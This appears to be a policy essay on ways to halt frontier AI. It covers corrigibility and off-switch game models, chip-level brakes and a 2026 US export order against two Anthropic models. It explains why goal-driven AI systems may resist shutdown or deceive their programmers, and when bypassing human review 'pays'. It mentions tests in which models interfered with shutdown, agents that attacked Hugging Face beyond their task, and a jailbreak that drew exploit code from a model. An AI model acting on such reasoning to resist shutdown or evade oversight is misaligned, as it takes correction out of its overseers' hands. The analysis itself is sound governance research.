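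The proportionality requirement, the report to Congress and the right to go to court provide some protection. But Lieu's bill sets no end date for an order and no test for lifting it, so a secretary could leave a company shut down by doing nothing. The bill could include the FRONTIER Act's expiry dates and the California panel's duty to lift an order once the danger has passed, without delaying the first order.

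## Whether an AI system has reason to accept being switched off

Lieu's bill would let the government intervene when an AI system sabotages or interferes with an order to shut it down. Most shutdown plans assume that an agent may be fast and hard to trace but won't interfere with the switch. Whether it does depends partly on what it is trying to achieve. A system can have a "reason" to resist without having feelings. A chess program protects its queen because losing it makes winning less likely, and a system could protect its own operation in the same way.

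### Why a goal can turn the switch into an obstacle

The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarizes the argument as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose a robot's only goal is to deliver coffee, and it chooses whichever plan makes delivery most likely. Being switched off halfway would prevent delivery, so the robot has a reason to avoid it, even though nobody programmed it to preserve itself.

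In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argued that almost any goal gives an AI system reason to resist being switched off. It also gives the system reason to resist attempts to change the goal, because a system that judges the future by its present goal will rate a future with a different goal poorly. The system may understand that its programmers made a mistake and still have a reason to stop them from fixing it.

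They called a system corrigible if it cooperates with correction despite these incentives. Such a system must at least:

- tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- not manipulate or deceive its programmers;
- tend to repair safety measures that break, or at least report the fault;
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, including in any new systems it creates.

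Rewarding an AI system for shutting down when someone presses a button can give it a reason to influence whether the button is pressed. Suppose it expects 10 points from finishing its work. If the reward for shutting down is 2 points, it gains by keeping people away from the button. If the reward is 20, it gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. If the reward is exactly 10, it gains from neither, but it also has no reason to repair a broken button. Soares and colleagues proved general versions of the first two results. They also rejected penalties for deception, since a system with a reason to deceive would look for methods that the penalty did not cover. None of the solutions they examined met all their requirements.

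In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad says such arguments assume too much. A system may have several goals, and staying on might serve one but damage another, such as respecting people's wishes. A request to stop can also change what the system prefers. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what he finds on a walk, but drops it when asked. A machine could similarly treat a request to stop as evidence that continuing would do harm.

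### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) had already put this idea into mathematical form. In the game, a machine is considering an action worth *U* to a person. *U* can be positive or negative, and the machine does not know its value. The machine's goal is to get the best result for the person, and it has three options. It can act without asking, which yields *U*. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can defer, by telling the person its plan and letting her allow the action or switch the machine off.

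Assume for now that she knows *U* and never makes a mistake. She allows the action if *U* is positive and otherwise switches the machine off, so the result is *U* or 0, whichever is larger. Mathematicians write this as max(*U*, 0). If E stands for the average over everything the machine considers possible, weighted by probability, the three options are worth:

- acting: E[*U*]
- switching off: 0
- deferring: E[max(*U*, 0)]

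Whatever *U* turns out to be, max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as *U* and at least as large as 0. The same must be true of the averages:

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

Deferring is therefore never worse than the other two options, and it is better if the machine thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

Suppose *U* is equally likely to be +10 or −6. Acting is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2 on average. Deferring is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, because the person blocks the action whenever it would do harm. The machine would therefore lose 3 points on average by disabling its off switch.

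### When deferring stops paying

Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision a share *e* of the time, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.5 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.5 × 6 × *e* = 5 − 8*e*

If she errs 30% of the time, deferring is worth 2.6, which still beats acting. At 37.5% the two are equal. Above that, the machine gets better results for her by not asking. (The fixed error rate is a simplification. In the model used by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake.)

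The limit falls quickly as the machine becomes more confident:

| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate above which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5 | 37.5% |
| 75% | 6 | 7.5 | 16.7% |
| 90% | 8.4 | 9 | 6.3% |
| 99% | 9.84 | 9.9 | 0.6% |

A machine should sometimes not defer to a person who wants to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult in the car, where the child should not have an off switch.

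Wrongly blocking good actions gives the machine a reason to bypass human review, but failing to catch bad ones doesn't. If a person caught only 13.6% of bad actions, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, and never blocked a good one, deferring would still be worth about 2.4 in the 50% case, more than acting alone. A tired reviewer who approves nearly everything offers little protection, but she doesn't give the machine a reason to bypass her.

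Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, worked out the exact limit for a machine whose beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. If *β* measures how error-prone the person is, the machine defers as long as

|*μ*| ≤ *σ*² / 2*β*

Doubling the machine's uncertainty (*σ*) quadruples the range of *μ* in which it defers, and doubling *β* halves that range. But designers cannot simply maximize this uncertainty, because the machine would then be much less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a machine is hard to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it is underconfident.

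### Confident and wrong

A machine that is certain what a person wants gains nothing by asking. That is harmless if the machine is right, but it may be wrong. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, an essay by Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave, gives the example of a machine convinced that its user loves vanilla ice cream. When the user asks for chocolate, the machine concludes that the user is biased against admitting a preference for vanilla. It might dismiss a request to stop in the same way.

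Carey (2017) makes a related objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. The first version of an advanced system may have faulty code, and people need to be able to redirect it even then. The off-switch result holds only if the machine's beliefs about people are roughly right, but those beliefs may be what needs correcting. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) found that a machine whose model of human preferences leaves out something important may do better to obey, although blind obedience loses value when the model is good.

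Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, questions the theorem's assumptions. A machine might have no reason to wait for the person's decision if it does not value learning, or if it is not certain that the decision will reveal what she really prefers.

### What the person does not know

The discussion so far has assumed that the person knows the value of the action. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption and show that the AI's best policy can be to avoid the off switch, even if the person always reasons well.

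In their example, a woman wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs either an old or a new operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one of the two systems, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Code that matches the system earns 3 points on the old system and 5 on the new one. Running new code on the old system crashes it and loses 5 points, while running old code on the new system merely fails and loses 1.

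If the assistant always asks, she can't tell from the request which code it has. Her best policy is then to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, which earns an average of 1 point. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75, so by her own standards she is better off when it sometimes bypasses her.

Garber and colleagues found that an AI assistant can defer less to its user when she has more information. This problem disappears if she knows everything the assistant knows, because it can then always leave the decision to her. A bookkeeper approving a payment rarely knows that much, since the assistant has read the whole inbox and she sees only one screen.

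### More rounds, more agents and a price for asking

The original game ends after one decision, but real assistants do many tasks. Freedman and Gleave imagine 100 rounds in which one action is worth −1 and another +1. The machine proposes the bad action first, and the person tells it to shut down. If it obeys, it loses 99 chances to propose the good action, so it has a reason to stay on. Freedman and Gleave solve this by giving the person a third option, to reject the action without shutting the machine down.

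Asking also takes time. If each question subtracts 1 point in the example above, deferring to the person who errs 30% of the time is worth 1.6, and the machine should act alone. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) includes a penalty of this kind. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) includes penalties for both the question and the person's oversight, and gives each side private information. In one version, if the machine asks only when it has seen a warning sign, the person can infer from the question that it has seen one. If it asks every time, she can't infer this, and may block good actions along with bad ones.

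Agents that would each defer when acting alone may not defer when acting together. Agrawal and colleagues describe two agents that each control an advertising campaign, with one manager who can stop either. Each agent expects its own campaign to make money and the other's to lose it. If one waits for approval, the manager might run only the other campaign, so both launch without asking. In this example, each agent was only just willing to defer on its own, but the researchers report similar failures under several other assumptions. The problem does not arise when the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values.

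### Real models

Hadfield-Menell's machine has explicit probabilities for *U* and the goal of benefiting the person. Developers do not build language models this way, and no setting controls how uncertain a model is about human wishes. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) is closer to current practice because its machine learns over many steps, from rewards, when to defer, though its deference is only as reliable as those rewards.

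The attack on Hugging Face shows another way the game differs from real models. The game assumes that the machine's goal is to serve the person, and that assumption seems to have failed here. Making the agents less certain about what OpenAI wanted would hardly have helped, since they often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task.

In tests since 2025, some models have interfered with shutdown in artificial settings. Thorstad considers this weak evidence that future systems would resist a clear, well-explained request to stop if a catastrophe were at stake.

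### Training and an outside stop

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) gives three conditions under which a very capable system might accept shutdown: it values accepting limits, it cannot get around them however capable it is, or it is not capable enough to get around its current limits. The first depends on training, and the second requires a shutdown mechanism outside the system's reach. Developers cannot count on the third as models improve.

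Researchers have proposed several goals that would make a system accept being stopped. Under one proposal, from the philosopher Elliott Thornley and others, the system has no preference between running for longer or shorter, so it gains nothing by extending its run. Thorstad objects that such a system also gives up the good it could do with more time. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, scores an agent on the reward it predicts it would get if it could block changes to its goal without giving anything up, so actually blocking them earns nothing extra. The method worked in simple grid worlds and in language models that received it as a written instruction. Nayebi (2026) ranks obeying people and preserving their access to the off switch above the task, so that success at the task can never outweigh them. These ideas are promising, but results from grid worlds and written instructions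 are poor evidence of how a frontier agent with internet access would behave.

Developers can also reduce the loss from stopping a system. Suppose a wrongly blocked action loses 1 point instead of 10, because the system saves its work and the person soon lets it resume. In the earlier example, a machine that is 90% confident would then defer to someone who is wrong up to 40% of the time, compared with 6.3% before. So a pause that preserves unfinished work is useful even for a system that decides for itself whether to obey.

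But an emergency stop should not depend on that calculation, because people most need the stop when the system's judgement is faulty. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of Carey's argument, says shutdown should rest on weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified module works. A separate program that cuts an agent's network access could be such a module. It works whatever the model has learned, as long as someone triggers it and the agent cannot reach it.

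Training is meant to produce an agent that leaves its off switch alone even when it can reach it. Soares and colleagues thought it unwise to build "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot", because it may find a way around limits its makers thought were solid. They are right that an outside stop is a poor substitute for good training. But nobody can yet verify that the training has worked, especially when models recognise tests, so developers need both good training and an outside stop.

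Training and an outside stop together protect people less than multiplying their failure rates suggests. If training failed in one system in 20 and the outside stop failed one time in ten, both would fail together one time in 200 only if the failures were independent. They may not be, because a system whose training has failed may look for weaknesses in the stop. This is another reason to keep the stop on separate machines and accounts.

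## Brakes in chips and data centres

A stop mechanism that runs on separate machines and accounts is harder for an AI agent to reach, but the developer still owns it and decides when to use it. Some researchers and lawmakers want to build another layer of control into the specialised chips that every frontier developer needs. A chip keeps its built-in limits wherever it goes, so a government might be able to restrict the chip's use in a country where it cannot send inspectors.

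### Why hardware is easier to control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out many of the proposals that governments and companies now argue about. People can copy data, algorithms and trained models at almost no cost, but a seller can withhold chips. Training a frontier model takes thousands of them, in a data centre that is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity. Officials can count the chips and calculate how much computing they can do.

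A few companies also dominate chip production, and some steps depend on a single company. By comparison, a group of supplier states restricts exports of civilian goods that could help build nuclear weapons, and each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022 and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so a rule could cover them without affecting phones and laptops.

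Sastry and colleagues were much less sure that chips could enforce rules by themselves, calling such designs highly speculative and unproven. Since then, governments have done more to find out who has the chips than to control what the chips do.

### Checking who rents the chips

A cloud provider can ask who is renting its chips, refuse to serve a customer or cut one off later. Sastry and colleagues suggest making access to large amounts of compute conditional, for example on an audit of the model. They would have regulators rather than providers set the conditions, because providers earn money by accepting customers.

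In November 2026 the United States adopted customer checks aimed mainly at China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wants to stop companies from renting abroad the chips they may not import (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The requirement applies worldwide and includes companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places. The rule also covers the use of chips to train models for such companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

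Suppliers must ask foreign data centres about their customers. If a data centre refuses to answer, the supplier must resolve the doubt before going ahead, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If a data centre in Malaysia starts renting chips to a Chinese company, it may also need American permission, even if it installed the chips years ago.

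American jurisdiction therefore follows the chip into another country. It is unclear whether the law allows this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had advised that renting out computing power fell outside its export rules, and that BIS had supported a bill to extend its authority.

The rule applies above a threshold equal to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to TechCrunch, as cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Sastry and colleagues assume that an H100 can perform 990 trillion operations a second and that training uses 30% of this capacity. At that rate, 750 chips would take about 14 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the FRONTIER Act would apply. But in about five days they could perform 10²³ operations, more than it took to train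 AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The threshold therefore prevents frontier training but still allows the training of some powerful specialised models.

Customer checks also depend on honest answers. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and a major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped provide restricted chips to China, according to Lau and colleagues. Knowing who a customer is also does little to predict what its models will do. OpenAI, for example, would have passed all these checks before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

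### Reporting large training runs

Governments can also require developers or cloud providers to report training runs above a certain size. President Biden's 2023 executive order set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations and requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching it or learning that they will.

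Reporting a training run doesn't stop it, but officials can hardly pause a run they don't know about. A dishonest developer could leave a run out, or describe one large run as several small ones. To catch this, officials could compare the reports with the number of chips in a data centre and the electricity it uses. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. Electricity use shows how heavily the chips are being used, but not whether they are being used to train a new model or to run an existing one.

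### Finding a chip

A chip can show roughly where it is by replying to a message from a server at a known location. Signals travel through ordinary optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives two milliseconds after the server sent the message, the chip can be at most 200 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot speed it up. A chip in Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so its reply would reach a server there at least 26 milliseconds after the server sent the message. To prevent another machine from replying in its place, the chip has to sign the reply with a key that only it holds.

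Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, now promotes this idea as a form of compliance. On 30 November 2026 it announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software estimates the chips' location from server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It already covers more than 100,000 chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not said how it will penalise customers who refuse to install it.

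Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. Parts of Johor, the Malaysian state with many of the region's data centres, are within 20 miles of Singapore, so the software might not show which country a chip is in. But it could easily distinguish both places from Shenzhen, which is enough to catch a chip smuggled into China and connected to the internet.

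A careful smuggler would keep the chip offline. The lack of contact would show that something was wrong, but not where the chip had gone, so somebody would have to visit the data centre where it was supposed to be.

### Proving what a chip is running

With remote attestation, a chip calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with its built-in key. A regulator elsewhere can compare that fingerprint with the one for approved software. If somebody has altered the software, the fingerprints will not match.

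Fleet Intelligence includes a limited version for Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), it can confirm that the parts are genuine and nobody has tampered with their configuration. This doesn't prove what a model is for, because the same approved training program could produce a medical model or one that breaks into computers, depending on the data. Sastry and colleagues concede that no mechanism can separate good AI from bad. They suggest chips could keep protected logs of their work, which a regulator could check afterwards against specific rules.

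Designers could also use a blunter limit that doesn't require judging what the software is doing. Each chip would exchange data at full speed only with a fixed group of other chips, and more slowly with the rest. Researchers could still do useful work on a small group of chips, but training a frontier model would be very inefficient. Sastry and colleagues leave open how slow the outside connections would have to be, and warn that the limit could affect harmless work.

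### A licence that runs out

A chip could also be designed to stop working unless somebody keeps renewing its licence. In the version Sastry and colleagues describe, a regulator approves each renewal, the chip's manufacturer runs the system, and the chip stops or slows down when its licence expires. This resembles the dead-man's device on a train, because the regulator can stop the chip by doing nothing.

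An offline licence lets the chip work without any connection until the expiry date. Suppose the licence lasts 30 days and the regulator refuses to renew it. The chip can then run for

time left = 30 days − time since the last renewal

If each renewal lasts 30 days and the last one was 10 days ago, the chip can run for another 20 days. If the owner can renew only on the expiry date, a refusal stops the chip at once. But an owner who can renew every day will always have at least 29 days left, so anyone who expects a refusal will renew as often as possible. The regulator should therefore plan for the chip to keep running for the full 30 days after a refusal.

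The table shows how much 100,000 H100 chips could do in that time, at the same 30% of capacity.

| Length of licence | Operations after the last renewal | Share of a run of 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 3% |
| 7 days | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 18% |
| 30 days | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 77% |
| 90 days | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 231% |

With a 30-day licence, a developer that was already a quarter of the way through such a run could finish it after the refusal. A one-day licence would be a much better brake, but a day-long fault in the renewal system would stop every chip that depended on it, including those serving hospitals. Even a one-day licence would be too slow to stop an attack like the Medicare break-in.

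The chip also needs a clock that its owner cannot turn back. Designers could avoid relying on a clock by licensing a number of operations instead of a number of days. A licence worth 30 days at full speed would then last 60 days at half speed, but it would allow the same amount of training.

### Three states out of five

A licence still leaves one regulator in charge. Sastry and colleagues also describe a system in which chips begin a large job only after several parties have signed it electronically. They compare this to the locks on nuclear weapons that require more than one authorised person to open. In their version every party must sign, but designers could require fewer signatures.

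Suppose five states hold keys and a training run needs three signatures. To block it, enough states must refuse that fewer than three remain:

refusals needed = 5 − 3 + 1 = 3

The chips count only signatures, so an absent state has the same effect as one that refuses. Three absent states stop the run even if the other two approve. If two are absent, any one of the remaining three can block the run.

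The last column of the next table assumes that each state is absent 10% of the time, independently of the others.

| Signatures needed | Refusals or absences that block a run | Chance that absences alone block it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 41% |

Requiring all five signatures gives every state a veto, but it would stall two runs in five for reasons unrelated to safety. Whether requiring only three is a good compromise depends on which states are involved. Three close allies could approve or block any run, leaving the other two states with no influence. Allies may also withdraw together, which makes a halt more likely than the table shows.

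The states would also need to know what they were approving, but developers would not want to show their methods to foreign governments. Cryptographic proofs might confirm a few facts about a training run without revealing the rest, though Sastry and colleagues say this needs more research. A vote before training would also come too early for anyone to know what the model will be able to do. States could vote again at several points during the run, but absences could stop the run at any of these votes.

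Using the same votes to renew licences would be more dangerous, because three absent states would block new training and switch off chips that people were already using for other work. Slowing those chips when their licences expire would be a safer default than stopping them completely.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, the leading American bill on chip controls, requires neither expiring licences nor votes. The version senators introduced in 2025 would have required location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days. A House committee approved a softer version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. That version did not make location tracking or remote shutdown compulsory, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

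Bill Huizenga, the Republican congressman leading the effort, proposed adding the measure to the annual defence bill in June. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a way of checking whether exported chips have gone somewhere forbidden. The department could choose location signals, on-site audits or regular statements from a trusted company. It could waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness.

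Huizenga's text does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a device that disables chips outside an approved area, or physical changes to hardware. The requirements also would not apply to chips in the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. The Act would help officials find smuggled chips, but it would not slow American training runs. Its most useful contribution to later brakes may be authorizing Commerce to keep a record of where exported chips are and who uses them.

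Laiba Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal experience, notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the March version calls for "periodic" audits, which could allow owners to move illegal chips before the inspectors arrive. Huizenga's June text uses the same word. Commerce could solve this by making the visits random.

The chip industry said in March that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. The representatives put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's announcement about Fleet Intelligence later that month supports Foster's account, though software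 that works for willing customers could still fail against smugglers.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to include the Act in the final defence bill. The Act was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

### China and the remote switch

China objected to remote controls before any American law required them. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking and to claims that Nvidia already had the technology to locate chips and disable them remotely. It published no evidence that the H20 contained a hidden kill switch. Nvidia denied that its chips had one, and its head of security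 argued that adding kill switches would help hackers and hostile states.

The suspicion is hard to dispel because a buyer cannot easily prove that a complicated chip contains no hidden control. Other machines already have such controls. In 2022, CNN reported that Russian troops had taken farm machinery from a dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine, and that the thieves discovered in Chechnya that someone had locked it remotely. The lock helped the dealer, but it also showed farmers elsewhere that somebody could disable their tractors from another country.

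If one state held the switch, it would have similar power over every data centre that used the chips, and could use that power to demand concessions in a trade dispute. Sastry and colleagues warn that hackers, or even an AI system, might also misuse the switch, which is a good reason to keep its keys offline.

Buyers who fear the switch have a reason to choose chips without one. Sastry and colleagues predicted that restrictions would encourage China to build a supply chain free of American involvement. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, according to Eastland. Controls built into future Nvidia chips would therefore reach few Chinese developers other than those who smuggle the chips or rent them abroad.

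### Ways around the hardware

Many chips are already in use without these controls. Fleet Intelligence covers a small share of the millions that Nvidia has sold. Huizenga's text applies when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so a chip that stays with its current owner in a foreign data centre could escape the requirement. Older chips' share of the world's computing power would shrink if the total kept growing quickly. If the total doubled every year, chips sold before a new rule would provide at most an eighth of it after three years.

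Owners can also tamper with chips, since they have physical possession and can spend months on the problem. Sastry and colleagues expect limits in hardware to be harder to remove than limits in software. The cost per chip matters most. A physical modification costing $10,000 a chip would add $1 billion to the price of a 100,000-chip cluster, but a software trick that worked on one chip could work on all of them for almost nothing. Huizenga's text sensibly requires Commerce to estimate the cost of tampering on a large scale.

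Better algorithms reduce the amount of computing that a given ability requires. If that amount halved every year, a run that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ after three years. The 100,000 chips in the earlier example could then complete it in about five days. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but they would have to supervise more companies each time. Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models will probably still need the largest clusters. If so, chip controls could still delay the spread of a dangerous new ability, but not contain it permanently.

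Some dangerous work needs very few chips. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model, with one chip and $200. No plausible limit on data centres would have stopped them, and a limit strict enough to do so would cover many ordinary computers.

Monitoring that much private computing would be a serious intrusion. Even in large data centres, records of what chips are doing can reveal trade secrets and customers' personal information. Sastry and colleagues would therefore exclude consumer hardware and small-scale computing and give regulators as little data as possible, perhaps only a yes or no on whether a job followed the rules. Fleet Intelligence sends its readings to an Nvidia service, and customers can use those readings in American export inspections. If a data centre in Nairobi installed the software, Kenyan officials would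 still need their own law or agreement to see the readings.

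## When one state's order takes effect worldwide

A government can stop AI abroad without controlling any chips. It can give an order to a developer under its jurisdiction, or set conditions that foreign companies must meet before they sell to its people. The United States gave such an order in June 2026, and two of the most capable models in the world went offline everywhere within hours. The European Union relies on conditions for selling in its market, and has been able to enforce its rules on such models since August.

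### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

At 5.21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. Lutnick ordered the company not to give foreign nationals access to either model, anywhere in the world, without a licence from his department, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed, Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic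 models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports.

The order took effect at once. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of the customers, reports in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

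Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The first organisations to regain access were all American. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government on access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including foreign ones.

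*US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that Lutnick attached conditions to lifting the controls. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could bring the controls back if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

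Anthropic also added a filter to Fable 5 to satisfy the government, and admits that the filter flags harmless coding requests more often than before. The order therefore still affects people outside the United States. If the filter flags a routine request from a programmer in Lagos, for example, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for something it does. These letters take effect without public consultation, and the Commerce Department had used them before, mainly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

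The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

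The order was novel in treating the use of a model as an export. When someone in Nairobi sends Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on the host's servers and only the answer goes to Kenya. BIS, the department's export bureau, had advised three times since 2009 that using cloud software remotely is not an export, and the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export controls.

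Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But a user of Fable 5 never sees its weights, design or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it would be a considerable stretch to call a chatbot's answer a release of the technology behind it.

The government could reply that users can extract the technology bit by bit through distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But the same rules exempt compiled programs, even though a skilled person can sometimes work out the source code from them. It is hard to see why the law should treat laborious copying differently for models.

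In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) suggests a better argument, that an individual answer might count as controlled technology if it contains information needed for a cyberattack. That fits the government's concern, but Lutnick restricted entire models and did not identify any dangerous kind of answer. He also applied a rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence to every foreigner, so a nurse in Norway, for example, needed a licence too. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former adviser at the department, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*.

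No court has settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, asked a federal court on 23 June to cancel the order. It dropped the case once access returned, as its lawyers note in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The order worked for 18 days even though its legal theory may be wrong, because a company facing prosecution will usually obey an order before challenging it.

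### Reasons and objections

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Rozenshtein summarises the government's side as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the government reluctantly turned to export controls. Sacks considered the fault serious enough to make a cyber weapon usable. In his letter, Lutnick referred to the risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence.

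In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same evening, Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence. It described the flaws as minor and already known. It argued that no developer can prevent every such bypass, so recalling models over narrow ones would stop almost all new releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

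Anthropic later gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. If that is right, an attacker who had read the Amazon report could still get the demonstration from another model after Fable 5 was withdrawn. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and they covered only what was in that report. Fable 5 had been released three days earlier and might have had a worse weakness that nobody had found yet.

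The new filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, which gives the government's account some support. Anthropic was able to do what Sacks says officials had asked for, though it took over two weeks. But Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

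The government has published no technical evidence that would settle this. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own risk evaluation, not on a phone call from Amazon. He also confirmed that other departments had conducted no review and said none was necessary, S&P Global (2026) reports.

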